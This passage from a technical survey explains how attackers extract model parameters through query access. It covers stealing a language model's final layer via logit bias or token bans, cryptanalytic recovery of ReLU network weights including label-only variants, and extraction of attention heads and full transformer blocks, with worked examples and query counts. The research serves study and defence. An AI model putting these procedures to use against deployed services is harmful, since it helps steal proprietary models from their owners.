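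Their finding is evidence that this kind of theft doesn't need logprobs or a numerical logit bias. Even if an API only lets callers ban tokens, an attacker can recover the whole ranking by repeatedly asking for the next token and then banning it. Carlini and colleagues had suggested replacing logit bias with a ban list to stop their attack.

The ranking has to be very long, though. Finlayson, Grivas and colleagues needed roughly the top 16,000 of Pythia-70M's 50,304 tokens before the stolen layer resembled the target more closely than the layer of a sibling model trained on slightly different data. On Olmo 3 8B, the top 4,096 tokens were not enough. An API that returns only the 20 most likely tokens, with no way to change which ones they are, provides far too few.

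### What its discoverers thought it was worth

Carlini and colleagues had the basic idea in 2020 but saw no interesting use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on the APIs of commercial language models. They disclosed the attack to the affected companies, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs before publication. Carlini and colleagues write that there "appear to be no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer". They do not expect to steal an exact copy of an entire production model. They think their method is unlikely to extend to the layers below, because a single non-linear step is enough to make it fail.

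"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" gives several reasons why the result matters even though it reveals only one layer. The model's width is often a good guide to its total size, which companies keep secret. Knowing one layer makes the model slightly less of a black box, which might help with other attacks, and changes in that layer might reveal how a provider's fine-tuning service works. The paper's main reason is that nobody had previously extracted any precise information about the parameters of a deployed transformer. Most researchers, including those who later achieved it, had considered such extraction impractical. Two ordinary-looking API settings were enough, and providers such as Anthropic that had never offered logit bias were not vulnerable.

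In 2024, Finlayson and colleagues drew nearly the opposite policy conclusion from the same mathematics: companies had no need to change their APIs. They argued that knowing the width does not help a competitor build a better model, and that cheaper access to complete outputs only makes known attacks more efficient. They considered the ability to check up on providers worth more than the secrecy lost. The two groups agree that the layer itself is of little use to a thief, and disagree mainly about what extracting it might lead to. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether precise extraction of this kind is any more dangerous to a provider than training a copy on its model's answers.

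## Recovering every weight of a small network

Researchers have recovered the weights of every layer of small ReLU networks, not just the final one, from queries alone. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated the problem as codebreaking. A block cipher, a standard tool for encrypting data, alternates linear steps that involve a secret key with non-linear steps that are public. A ReLU network has the same structure, with the weights in place of the key. Codebreakers attack a cipher by choosing pairs of inputs that differ slightly and comparing the outputs. Neural networks, unlike ciphers, are not designed to withstand this attack.

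### Straight pieces and bends

A ReLU unit, or neuron, adds a bias to the weighted sum of its inputs. It is on when this total is positive; otherwise it is off and outputs zero.

As long as no neuron switches between on and off, every step of the computation is linear, so the output changes at a constant rate as the input moves. When one neuron's total passes through zero, that neuron switches and the slope of the output changes abruptly. The graph of a ReLU network with one input is therefore a chain of straight segments, and with many inputs it consists of flat pieces that meet along creases. Researchers call an input where a neuron switches a critical point. An attacker who finds one learns that some neuron's total is exactly zero there.

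### A network with one input and two neurons

Suppose the secret network is

$$f(x) = 1.5\,\text{ReLU}(2x - 2) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(-x + 4) + 1$$

The first neuron is on when $x$ is above 1, and the second when $x$ is below 4. This gives three straight segments:

| Input | Neurons that are on | Output | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Second | $9 - 2x$ | −2 |
| From 1 to 4 | Both | $x + 6$ | 1 |
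| Above 4 | First | $3x - 2$ | 3 |

The attacker knows that there are two hidden neurons but can only send values of $x$ and read the output. The attacker first looks for the bends. Queries at 0 and 0.1 return 9 and 8.8, so the slope there is −2. Queries at 5 and 5.1 return 13 and 13.3, so the slope there is 3. If there were only one bend in between, it would be where the two lines meet, at $x = 2.2$ with an output of 4.6. The network returns 8.2 there, so there must be more than one bend.

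The attacker therefore splits the interval and measures again at 2.5, where the output is 8.5 and the slope is 1. The line through this point with that slope meets the left-hand line at $x = 1$, with a predicted output of 7, and the right-hand line at $x = 4$, with a predicted output of 10. The network returns those values, so the bends are at 1 and 4. Carlini and colleagues used this trick because a binary search needs another query for each extra bit of precision.

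The attacker next recovers the weights, up to scale. A neuron with weight $w$ and bias $b$ switches where $wx + b = 0$, so the bend at 1 means $b = -w$ for one neuron, and the bend at 4 means $b = -4w$ for the other. The slope jumps by 3 at the first bend and by 2 at the second. Each jump equals the size of $w$ times the weight from that neuron to the output. The attacker cannot separate these two factors and doesn't need to. Setting the size of each $w$ to 1 gives output weights of 3 and 2.

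The signs remain open. The first neuron could be $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ or $\text{ReLU}(1-x)$, since both bend at 1. The slope jump cannot settle the matter, because for any number $z$

$$\text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(-z) = z$$

Swapping one version for the other only adds a straight line, which leaves every bend as it was. The attacker can, however, compare the slope to the left of both bends with what each combination of signs predicts:

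| First neuron | Second neuron | Predicted slope below $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ | $\text{ReLU}(x-4)$ | 0 |
| $\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ | $\text{ReLU}(x-4)$ | −3 |
| $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ | $\text{ReLU}(4-x)$ | −2 |
| $\text{ReLU}(1-x)$ | $\text{ReLU}(4-x)$ | −5 |

The measured slope is −2, which fits only the third combination. At $x = 0$ these two neurons contribute 8 to the output, and the network returned 9, so the output bias is 1. The stolen network is

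$$\hat f(x) = 3\,\text{ReLU}(x-1) + 2\,\text{ReLU}(4-x) + 1$$

The recovered network matches the original up to symmetries. The order of the neurons is unknown, and the first neuron's weight and bias are half the secret ones while its output weight is twice the secret one. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) describes two more changes that no query can detect, which are merging two neurons that have identical weights and biases and deleting a neuron whose output the next layer multiplies by zero.

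### More inputs and more layers

A neuron with many inputs has a weight for each of them. At a critical point, the attacker measures the slope of the output along every input on both sides of the crease, then subtracts one set of slopes from the other. The other neurons' contributions cancel, leaving the target neuron's weights multiplied by a common factor. If the slope along the first input changes by 4 and the slope along the second by −12, the second weight is −3 times the first. Researchers call this list of ratios the neuron's signature.

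In a network with several layers, the search finds critical points from every layer. The attacker picks out the first-layer ones by keeping only the signatures that recur. A first-layer neuron's crease runs straight through the whole input space, so any two critical points on it give the same signature. A deeper neuron's crease changes direction whenever it meets a crease from an earlier layer, so if the attacker treats its critical points as first-layer ones, their signatures look random and almost never match.

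Once the attacker knows the first layer, signs included, they can calculate its output for any input. The remaining network has one layer fewer, and the attacker repeats the procedure on it. Carlini and colleagues call this peeling off a layer. The second layer is harder because the attacker can no longer change its inputs one at a time. The first layer's neurons never output negative numbers, and on average half of them are off. The attacker moves the network's input in random directions, calculates how the known layer responds, and solves a set of linear equations for the signature. Each critical point yields only the weights from neurons that are on at that point, so the attacker combines partial signatures from several critical points until no weights are missing. The output layer has no ReLU after it, so the attacker can find all its weights by solving ordinary linear equations.

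Small errors grow quickly from one layer to the next. In the 2020 experiments, measuring slopes gave the first layer's weights to within about one part in a million. The error grew to about one in 10,000 in the second layer, which could make the third impossible to recover. To correct this, Carlini and colleagues used the rough copy to calculate where a neuron's critical points should be, queried the network to find the true ones nearby, and solved for the weights again. This typically cut the relative error from about 3 in 100,000 to 3 in 100 billion.

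Recovering the signs was the bottleneck. If each layer is much narrower than the one before, the attacker can find an input change that affects only one neuron in the target layer. If the output doesn't change, the neuron is off on that side. In most networks no such input change exists, so Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs in the layer, as in the example above. There are about a million combinations for a layer of 20 neurons and about $10^{77}$ for a layer of 256.

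### What the 2020 attack recovered

Carlini and colleagues tested the attack on networks with up to three hidden layers. The first column gives the number of inputs, then the number of neurons in each hidden layer, then the number of outputs:

| Network | Parameters | Queries | Largest error in any weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 600,000 | $8 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | $1 \times 10^{-9}$ |
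| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 66,000 | $1 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | 140,000 | $7 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | 230,000 | $7 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 370,000 | $1 \times 10^{-12}$ |

Recovering the largest network, which recognises handwritten digits, took less than an hour and about 30 queries per parameter. An earlier attack by Jagielski and colleagues on a network of the same shape left an error of about 0.3 in the worst weight. The deeper networks in the table are tiny, with at most 40 neurons in a layer, and they mostly get narrower from one layer to the next.

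### Finding the signs one neuron at a time

Canales-Martínez and colleagues removed the need to try every combination. Their main technique, the neuron wiggle, starts at a critical point of the target neuron and moves the input slightly in the direction that changes the neuron's total the most, then from the same point in the opposite direction. When the neuron is on, the change passes through it to the output, but when it is off, the ReLU blocks the change. The side with the larger change in output is therefore probably the side where the neuron is on.

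This is only a probability because the other neurons in the layer move too. In a layer of 256 neurons with random weights, each of the others moves about a sixteenth as much as the target, but their combined movement is about as large as the target's and sometimes cancels it. The attacker therefore repeats the test at 200 critical points and takes a majority vote. Each neuron takes little computation, and the total grows as a fixed power of the network's size (polynomial time) instead of doubling with every extra neuron (exponential time).

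Canales-Martínez and colleagues tried this on a network that sorts small colour pictures from CIFAR-10 into ten classes, such as aeroplanes and cats. It has 3,072 inputs, eight hidden layers of 256 neurons, and 1,249,802 parameters. They could find the signs for the first two hidden layers and the last one by solving linear equations, and they used the wiggle for the other five. Only 3 of the 1,280 signs in those five layers were wrong after the first vote. All three were among the least certain votes, which an attacker can settle by testing more critical points.

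They estimate that finding all 2,048 signs would take about half an hour on a 256-core computer. The experiment assumed the attacker already had the signatures, so it didn't recover all 1.25 million parameters from scratch. At the NeurIPS conference in 2024, Foerster and others presented an attack that recovered both signatures and signs. It spent most of its running time on signatures, and the networks it targeted had at most 100 hidden neurons. Liu and others presented a complete attack on deeper trained networks at the Eurocrypt conference in 2026. All these attacks read the network's exact numerical output.

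### When the answer is only a label

In 2020, Carlini and colleagues listed a few countermeasures that would easily break their attack, including returning only the predicted label. The attacker cannot measure a slope from the label alone. An image that the network labels "dog" usually keeps that label when a neuron switches, so the attacker doesn't notice the switch.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, showed that the labels a network returns can be enough to recover its weights. They searched for points on the decision boundary, where a tiny change in the input changes the label. Around each point the network is linear, and the direction of the boundary there determines that linear function up to scale. For a network with $n$ hidden neurons, $n + 1$ suitably chosen points determine all the weights, apart from one constant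 that multiplies the whole output and doesn't affect the labels.

But the attacker cannot tell which points are suitable and has to try combinations. The work grows roughly as $n \times 2^{n^2+n+k}$, where $k$ is the number of hidden layers. With four neurons in one layer this comes to about 8 million steps, and with ten neurons to more than $10^{34}$. Chen and colleagues never attacked more than four hidden neurons. Their largest network had 100,489 parameters only because it had 25,120 inputs. Extracting it took about 107 million queries and left an error of about one in 10 million in the worst weight. Each attack finished within several hours on a single processor core. The method works only for networks that choose between two classes.

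Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, found a way to detect individual neurons from bends in the decision boundary. The boundary is flat until a neuron switches, because the scores on either side of it are linear. An attacker can follow the boundary by checking labels on both sides until it bends, and the bend must be a critical point.

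With three inputs, the neuron's crease is a plane that the attacker cannot detect directly. The decision boundary consists of two flat pieces that meet along a line in that plane. One line does not determine the plane, because many planes contain it. A second line in the same plane, from a different part of the input space, determines the plane and therefore the neuron's signature. The same reasoning works with 3,072 inputs.

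To find the sign, the attacker follows the boundary away from the bend in both directions and measures the distance to the next bend caused by a later layer. On the side where the target neuron is on, its changing output makes later neurons change faster, so the next bend tends to come sooner. Later neurons change only about 1.2 times as fast on that side, so the attacker again takes a vote across many measurements. If each measurement is right only 55% of the time, about 1,000 of them give 99% confidence.

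Carlini and colleagues tested this on a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden neurons in four layers and 935,370 parameters. They usually recovered each neuron's weights to at least 18 bits, or about five decimal digits, and finding the signs took about 8.5 hours. The experiment took several shortcuts that a real attacker could not:

- The program calculated the direction of the decision boundary from the network's own weights instead of finding it by queries.
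- When attacking each layer, it assumed that the attacker had recovered all the earlier layers perfectly.
- The reported time left out the job of working out which bends belong to the same neuron, which the researchers thought would take weeks if done naively.

The result is good evidence that labels contain the information needed to recover the weights and that the individual steps work, but it is weaker evidence about the resources the whole attack requires.

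### Neurons that never switch off

Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) dispute the word "polynomial" in that paper's title. In *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, they point out that the attack can recover a neuron only if the attacker finds inputs where it switches on or off. The claim that the attack is polynomial therefore assumes that a reasonable number of queries will reveal such inputs for every neuron.

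In trained networks with high accuracy, some neurons stayed on, or stayed off, under a very large number of queries. The number of queries needed to make some neurons switch grew exponentially with the depth of the layer. If a neuron is on for every possible input, no number of queries will recover it this way.

A neuron that is always off does not harm the attack, because it contributes nothing to the output. One that is always on does contribute, and Ito and colleagues argue that even one can stop the hard-label attack. The next layer takes input from that neuron, so an attacker who ignores it gets that layer's inputs wrong, and the errors are too large for the attack to continue. Canales-Martínez and colleagues, whose attack reads numerical outputs, had expected such a neuron to be harmless, because a neuron that never switches is just a linear step that the next layer's recovered weights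 can absorb. They also found none in their trained network. Carlini and colleagues had described such neurons as rare.

Their own remedy, cross-layer extraction, resembles the absorption that Canales-Martínez and colleagues had in mind, but makes it an explicit step. Neurons in the next layer do switch, and their creases depend on the missing neuron's output, so the attacker can use them to work out the combined effect of the missing neuron and the weights that follow it. If two neurons in a layer are always on, the attacker learns their joint contribution to the next layer but not how much each contributes. The copy matches the original as long as these neurons stay in their usual state, which they do for all but an exponentially small share of inputs.

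The objection therefore convincingly corrects the general claim, because recovering each neuron's own weights can take exponentially many queries in a deep network and is sometimes impossible. But the objection is much less reassuring for a model's owner, since a thief rarely needs the original weights of a neuron that behaves the same way on practically every input.

### The attacks of August and September 2026

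Two later papers dealt with other obstacles that the 2024 experiment had skipped. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, August 2026) tackles one of them, how to group the bends by neuron. (The lead author, Zirui Chen, is not the Yi Chen of the 2024 attack.) The paper replaces the slow comparison of two bends with a much simpler calculation, which derives an approximate signature from each bend separately. Two bends belong to the same neuron if their approximate signatures point in nearly the same or opposite directions. For 2,000 bends, this took about a minute, compared with an estimated 847 hours for the original method.

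They also estimated that the original grouping would have taken about 826,000 hours, or 94 years, for the first layer alone of a network with the same layout as the 2024 target. That is far longer than "weeks". They timed a small sample of comparisons and multiplied, so a better implementation might be much faster. Even so, the estimate suggests that the omitted step was the slowest part of the attack.

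The faster method made it possible to recover signatures from labels alone. The first target in this table is a network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained on handwritten digits, and the second is LeNet-5, a classic small image-recognition network.

| Target | Recovered | Queries | Hours | Largest error in any weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network, layer 1 | All signatures | 21 million | 0.05 | $5 \times 10^{-14}$ |
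| Digit network, layer 2 | All signatures | 1.8 billion | 4.2 | $4 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| Digit network, layer 3 | 26 of 64 signatures | 4.9 billion | 6.6 | $1 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| LeNet-5, both convolutional layers | All weights | 2.1 billion | 12.7 | $1 \times 10^{-11}$ |

The second layer took nearly 90 times as many queries as the first. On the larger CIFAR-10 network, the researchers still used its internals to find the bends. They recovered all the signatures in the first layer and 238 of 256 in the second.

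In September, *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) presented what the three researchers believe is the first complete hard-label attack on trained deep networks that uses only queries. The attack includes cross-layer extraction, which addresses the problem they had raised the year before. An updated version of the 2024 paper had already included an attack with no inside access, but Ito and colleagues note that it targeted an artificial network that had not been trained.

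Their main improvement is finding signs without any extra queries. The attacker already knows the directions of the two flat pieces of decision boundary that meet at each bend. On the side where the neuron is on, its weights help determine the boundary's direction, so over many bends the angle between that direction and the neuron's signature varies more on that side. About 50 bends per neuron are usually enough. On a digit network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, this gave the right sign for 506 of the 510 neurons tested in layers two to five. Only two of the 512 neurons in those layers were always on or always off, but by the 2025 argument, one that is always on may be enough to stop an attack that ignores it.

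The complete attack worked on much smaller networks, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each, trained to recognise digits or items of clothing. It recovered every neuron except those that were always or almost always off. The copies gave the same label as the originals on more than 98% of 100,000 inputs. These inputs were random numbers, so the figure doesn't directly measure agreement on images of digits or clothing.

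Together, the two papers show that hard-label extraction works on networks with up to about 100 hidden neurons. Nobody has yet carried out all the steps without inside access on networks the size of those in the 2024 paper.

### Convolutional networks

Most image classifiers are not fully connected. In a convolutional layer, each neuron takes input from a small patch of the image, and all the neurons in a channel apply the same small grid of weights, called a kernel, to different patches. This is a special case of a fully connected layer with most weights set to zero, so Canales-Martínez and colleagues expected their method to work on it unchanged.

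Max pooling, a common next step that keeps only the largest of several neighbouring outputs, complicates the attack because the network also bends where two neighbours tie for the largest value. Zirui Chen and colleagues found a way to use these ties. At each one, the same kernel gives equal results on two different patches, which gives the attacker an equation in the kernel's weights. Every neuron in a channel has the same kernel, so the attacker can also combine bends from different neurons. The 2026 attack recovered LeNet-5 from labels this way. With the scores hidden, it needed about 13 times as many queries as an earlier attack on the same network, which used numerical outputs and took about 164 million.

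All these attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture: the number, type and size of the layers. In September 2026, Liu, Ma and colleagues removed this assumption for convolutional layers in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*. They noticed that the signatures reveal the architecture before the attacker knows the final weights. If a signature is zero everywhere except in a 5 by 5 pixel patch, the kernel is 5 by 5. The distance between neighbouring patches gives the step by which the kernel moves across the image. A signature with no zeros belongs to a fully connected layer. The number of distinct kernels gives the number of channels, and the signatures from ties show the size and spacing of the pooling windows.

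Liu and colleagues recovered the exact architecture of every model they tested, using a method that needs only a few additional queries and works with either numerical outputs or labels. They say the problem was already solved for fully connected networks, where the attacker only has to find the size of each layer. Keeping the architecture secret therefore offers little protection to networks that are otherwise vulnerable.

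### Activation functions other than ReLU

Every step so far depends on bends, so the attacks carry over most easily to other functions that have them. Leaky ReLU, for example, multiplies negative totals by a small number instead of replacing them with zero, and still has a bend at zero. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) reviews attacks on several such functions, covering both numerical outputs and labels. The procedure and degree of success vary by function.

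Smooth functions are a different problem because they have no critical points. The mathematician Charles Fefferman proved in 1994 that if a network is built from sigmoids, which are smooth S-shaped functions, its outputs for all possible inputs still determine its layout and weights, up to trivial changes. The proof did not provide a practical way to calculate them.

Asselineau and others presented work on further activation functions at the CRYPTO conference in 2026. Recent research also covers GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU that are common in language models. These functions share the property that made signs so troublesome in the two-neuron example. For SiLU, which multiplies its input $z$ by $1/(1+e^{-z})$,

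$$\text{SiLU}(z) - \text{SiLU}(-z) = z$$

Reversing the sign of a neuron's weights and bias changes the response only by a linear term, so its curved part is the same for either sign. An attacker has to find the sign from other evidence, and in some networks it may remain ambiguous.

### Conditions that the attacks share

The attacker must be able to send any list of real numbers as input. The 2024 attack by Yi Chen and colleagues located points on the decision boundary with a precision of $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-16}$. An ordinary image file allows 256 brightness levels per colour, so the smallest change on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 0.004. If a service accepted only image files, an attacker could not make the tiny changes that these methods depend on.

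The attacks also require the network to calculate very precisely. The experiments used 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 decimal digits, while a 16-bit number carries about three. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* (2026) concludes that the attacks do not apply to the larger convolutional networks it studies, which use 16-bit arithmetic. Low precision is a greater obstacle here than in recovering the final layer of a language model, where the attacker solves for only one layer and small errors cannot grow through later ones.

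The number of queries would be a problem on a paid service. At Amazon's 2016 price of about a hundredth of a cent per prediction, the 3 million queries for the largest network attacked in 2020 would cost about $300. The 1.8 billion queries for the second layer of the 2026 digit network would cost about $180,000. The researchers sent those 1.8 billion queries in 4.2 hours, or about 120,000 a second.

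Finally, the networks are small and simple. The largest, in which researchers recovered only the signs, has about 1.25 million parameters, while LLaMA 7B has more than 5,000 times as many. The two large CIFAR-10 targets classify only about 52% of test images correctly, compared with over 99% for the best image models, so they are useful only for research. Researchers have begun to adapt the approach to transformers, and *Cryptanalytic Extraction on a Single Full Transformer Block with Arbitrary Precision* (2026) targets one complete block.

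## Attention and complete transformer blocks

In 2024, Carlini and colleagues listed five obstacles to applying the attacks on small ReLU networks to a production language model: its token inputs, its activation functions, its size, the limited precision of its outputs, and components such as attention, normalisation and residual connections.

In 2026, researchers overcame some of these obstacles in the laboratory. They started with attention alone, then moved on to a complete transformer block, which a language model repeats many times between its input and final layer.

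### What attention computes

A transformer represents each token as a vector of $d$ numbers. Attention updates the vector of the last token, $q$, using the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_N$ of all the tokens so far, including $q$ itself. It multiplies $q$ by a query matrix $Q$ and each $x_i$ by a key matrix $K$, and the match between the two results is that token's score. A softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

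$$a_i = \frac{e^{x_i^\top W q}}{\sum_{j} e^{x_j^\top W q}}, \qquad W = K^\top Q$$

(Most models also divide the scores by a fixed number, which $W$ can absorb.) The layer then multiplies every token by a value matrix $V$, averages the results using these weights, and multiplies the average by an output matrix $O$. Most models do this several times in parallel with different matrices, and each copy is called a head.

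The outputs depend on $K$ and $Q$ only through their product. For example, doubling every entry of $Q$ and halving every entry of $K$ leaves all the scores unchanged. The outputs also depend on $V$ and $O$ only through their product. An attacker can therefore recover at most the two products for each head, which is enough to reproduce everything the head does.

### Learning a single head

*Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studies a single head whose output is one number. The value and output matrices combine into a vector $v$, and the output is the weighted average of $x_i \cdot v$. The attacker may send any sequence of real-valued vectors and wants to find the $d$ entries of $v$ and the $d^2$ entries of $W$.

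A token that is alone in its sequence gets a weight of 1 whatever its score, so the output is simply $x \cdot v$. Sending the $d$ unit vectors one at a time gives all of $v$. For $W$, the attacker sends two tokens. The last is the unit vector $e_j$, and the first is $e_j + u$ for some chosen vector $u$. With only two tokens, the softmax becomes the S-shaped function of logistic regression, $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, and the output is

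$$y = v_j + \sigma(u \cdot w_j)\,(u \cdot v)$$

where $w_j$ is the $j$-th column of $W$. The attacker knows everything here except $w_j$. Solving for $\sigma$ and taking the log-odds leaves a linear equation, as in the attack on logistic regression.

Suppose $d = 2$, the secret vector is $v = (3, 1)$ and the secret matrix has rows (1, 0.5) and (−1, 2). Two one-token queries return 3 and 1, which gives $v$. Four more queries give $W$:

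| First token | Last token | Output | Weight on the first token | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 5.1932 | 0.7311 | $W_{11} = 1$ |
| (1, 1) | (1, 0) | 3.2689 | 0.2689 | $W_{21} = -1$ |
| (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 2.8674 | 0.6225 | $W_{12} = 0.5$ |
| (0, 2) | (0, 1) | 1.8808 | 0.8808 | $W_{22} = 2$ |

In general the method takes $d^2 + d$ queries. In practice $K$ and $Q$ have far fewer rows than columns, so $W$ has a low rank $r$. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that a number of queries proportional to $rd$ is then enough. For a width of 4,096 and a rank of 128, $rd$ is 32 times smaller than $d^2$.

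The attack can also tolerate small errors in the model's outputs. A small error in a weight can cause a large error in its log-odds when the weight is close to 0 or 1. When the weight on the first token is 0.5, an error of 0.001 shifts the log-odds by only 0.004. At a weight of 0.999, the same error either lowers them by about 0.7 or raises them to infinity. The attacker therefore chooses vectors that keep the weights away from 0 and 1. If the parameters are bounded in size and $v$ meets a further condition, a number of queries proportional to $d^2$ still recovers the parameters to any desired accuracy, provided the outputs are accurate enough. The required output accuracy tightens only polynomially as $d$ grows. A variant that repeatedly halves an interval works when the model returns only a yes-or-no label.

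A single attention head is surprisingly easy to learn from queries. Researchers have found it much harder to learn a ReLU network that has one hidden layer with comparable guarantees, even though it looks about as simple.

### Several heads at once

With more than one head, the outputs no longer determine all the parameters, because different sets of heads can give the same output for every input, as Bhattamishra and colleagues prove. In the simplest case, two heads have the same $W$ and so weight the tokens identically. The output then depends only on the sum of their value vectors. If those vectors are (3, 1) and (1, 2), no query can distinguish them from (4, 3) and (0, 0).

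*Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (Kim and Kim, 2026) shows that once an attacker merges heads with the same $W$ and drops any whose combined value vector is zero, the outputs determine everything else about the model except the order of the heads. The attacker may be unable to recover the original separate heads, but this gives the owner little protection because the merged model behaves exactly like the original.

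The practical difficulty is that each output is a sum over all the heads. Kim and Kim separate them by repeating a token. They send one altered token, $q + tu$, followed by $m$ copies of $q$, and subtract the output for $q$ alone. In head $h$, the altered token counts for as much as some number $r_h$ of ordinary copies, so its weight is $r_h/(m + r_h)$. If $c_h$ is the difference that the alteration makes to the token's value in that head, the result is

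$$R(m) = \sum_{h} \frac{c_h\, r_h}{m + r_h}$$

Take two heads with $r_1 = 2$, $c_1 = 3$, $r_2 = 0.5$ and $c_2 = 4$. For one to four copies, the attacker measures 3.333, 2.3, 1.771 and 1.444. These four numbers fit only one fraction of the right form:

$$R(m) = \frac{8m + 7}{m^2 + 2.5m + 1}$$

The denominator is zero at $m = -2$ and $m = -0.5$, so $r_1 = 2$ and $r_2 = 0.5$, and the values $c_1$ and $c_2$ can then be calculated. The logarithms of $r_1$ and $r_2$ give the altered token's score minus an ordinary copy's score, which is 0.69 in one head and −0.69 in the other.

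The attacker does not yet know which score differences belong to the same head across different directions $u$. Suppose one direction gives differences of 0.69 and −0.69, and another gives 0.2 and 1.1. The attacker can match them by querying the sum of the two directions, because each head's differences add. The query gives 0.89 and 0.41 if 0.69 and 0.2 belong to the same head, and 1.79 and −0.49 if 0.69 and 1.1 do.

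The full procedure takes $4Hd^2 - 2H + 1$ queries for $H$ heads, or about 2.1 million for eight heads and a width of 256. It is exact if the outputs are exact. If the outputs are slightly off, the parameter error is at most a constant times the output error, but that constant depends on the target and can be arbitrarily large even when all the heads differ. Kim and Kim did their calculations with 180 digits.

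*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Multi-Head Softmax Attention Models* (Wang, Lei and colleagues, August 2026) also presents a multi-head attack. At ordinary 64-bit precision, the attack recovered a model with six heads, a width of 8 and only 432 unknown parameters to an accuracy of $2^{-51}$, close to the limit of the number format.

### A complete block

A transformer block contains more than attention. It first rescales each token's vector with RMSNorm, applies attention, and adds the result to the last token's original vector. This addition is a residual connection. The block then rescales the sum $z$, passes it through a feed-forward network $G$, and adds the result to $z$:

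$$z = x_N + \text{Attention}(X), \qquad F(X) = z + G(\text{RMSNorm}(z))$$

The attacks on attention do not work directly on a complete transformer block, because the attacker never sees the attention output by itself. The attacker cannot isolate the feed-forward network either, because its input depends on the unknown attention parameters.

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision*, dated 3 December, Zheng, Chen and Dong (2026) recovered all the parts from the complete block's outputs. The attacker knows the architecture, including the number of heads and neurons, and may send any sequence of real-valued vectors up to a set length and size. Each query returns only the $d$ numbers of $F(X)$ for the last token. The block has no positional encoding, the information that marks each token's position in the text.

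They attacked two kinds of feed-forward network, one using ReLU neurons with biases and the other using SwiGLU neurons without biases. SwiGLU is common in current language models. Each SwiGLU neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, applies the smooth function SiLU to one of them (the gate), and multiplies the result by the other sum.

### Taking the block apart

The attack first recovers a matrix $M$, the sum of all the heads' value products, using inputs on which the scores do not matter. In the ReLU version, the last token is a vector of zeros, which makes every score zero, so all the tokens get equal weight. The attacker fills part of the sequence with copies of one vector and the rest with zeros. Adding copies makes the attention output grow by a known factor without changing its direction. The normalisation before the feed-forward network removes almost all of this growth, so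 the network's contribution hardly changes. The residual connection passes the growth straight to the output, and the rate of growth gives the product of $M$ and the copied vector. Normalisation and the residual connection both help the attacker here, although both are on the 2024 list of obstacles.

In the SwiGLU version, a single token close to zero is enough, because the feed-forward output shrinks with the square of its input and becomes negligible. The attacker also sends the negative of the token and takes half the difference between the outputs, which cancels the squared part.

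The next step is to extract the feed-forward network. For a one-token sequence, the attention output depends only on the token and $M$, both of which the attacker now knows. They can therefore calculate $z$ and subtract it from the block's output to obtain the network's input and output as if it stood alone.

Earlier attacks on ReLU networks look for bends by taking tiny steps, but at low precision, rounding errors hide the differences those steps produce. Zheng and colleagues instead sample widely separated inputs and train a network with more neurons than the target (twice as many for ReLU) to match its outputs. The trained network should bend wherever the target does. The researchers then merge neurons that bend in the same place, discard the least important ones, and solve a system of linear equations to find the signs.

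For SwiGLU, the second derivatives of the trained network give the direction of each neuron's gate, an idea from Shi and Fu's attack on isolated feed-forward blocks. They leave the gate's sign ambiguous, as is the case for SiLU in general. In SwiGLU, however, flipping the gate's sign also flips the sign of the part of the output that stays the same when the input is negated, so comparing the responses to opposite inputs determines the gate's sign.

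The attacker then separates the heads. Negating every token leaves the scores unchanged, since each score multiplies two negated vectors, but it reverses the sign of the attention output. A sequence and its negative together give $2d$ numbers, which the attacker uses with the recovered feed-forward network to work out the $d$ entries of $z$. Subtracting the last token from $z$ leaves the attention output. The attacker next uses specially constructed sequences of seven and two tokens to recover each head's value product and then its $W$. Finally, the attacker adjusts all the parameters together to fit the complete block's outputs.

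### Errors and query counts

Zheng and colleagues ran the attack 72 times on blocks of five sizes, and every run succeeded. The largest blocks had a width of 256, eight heads and 1,024 feed-forward neurons, which comes to 788,224 parameters with ReLU and 1,049,088 with SwiGLU. The target did its own calculations in one of four number formats. FP64 and FP32 are the usual 64-bit and 32-bit formats. FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, and BF16 is the less precise of the two. For the largest blocks, the relative errors were:

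| Target's number format | Output error, ReLU | Output error, SwiGLU | Worst ReLU neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | $1.8 \times 10^{-15}$ | $2.2 \times 10^{-15}$ | $1.2 \times 10^{-14}$ |
| FP32 | $4.6 \times 10^{-7}$ | $5.5 \times 10^{-7}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| FP16 | 0.08% | 0.11% | 1.2% |
| BF16 | 0.66% | 0.82% | 3.1% |

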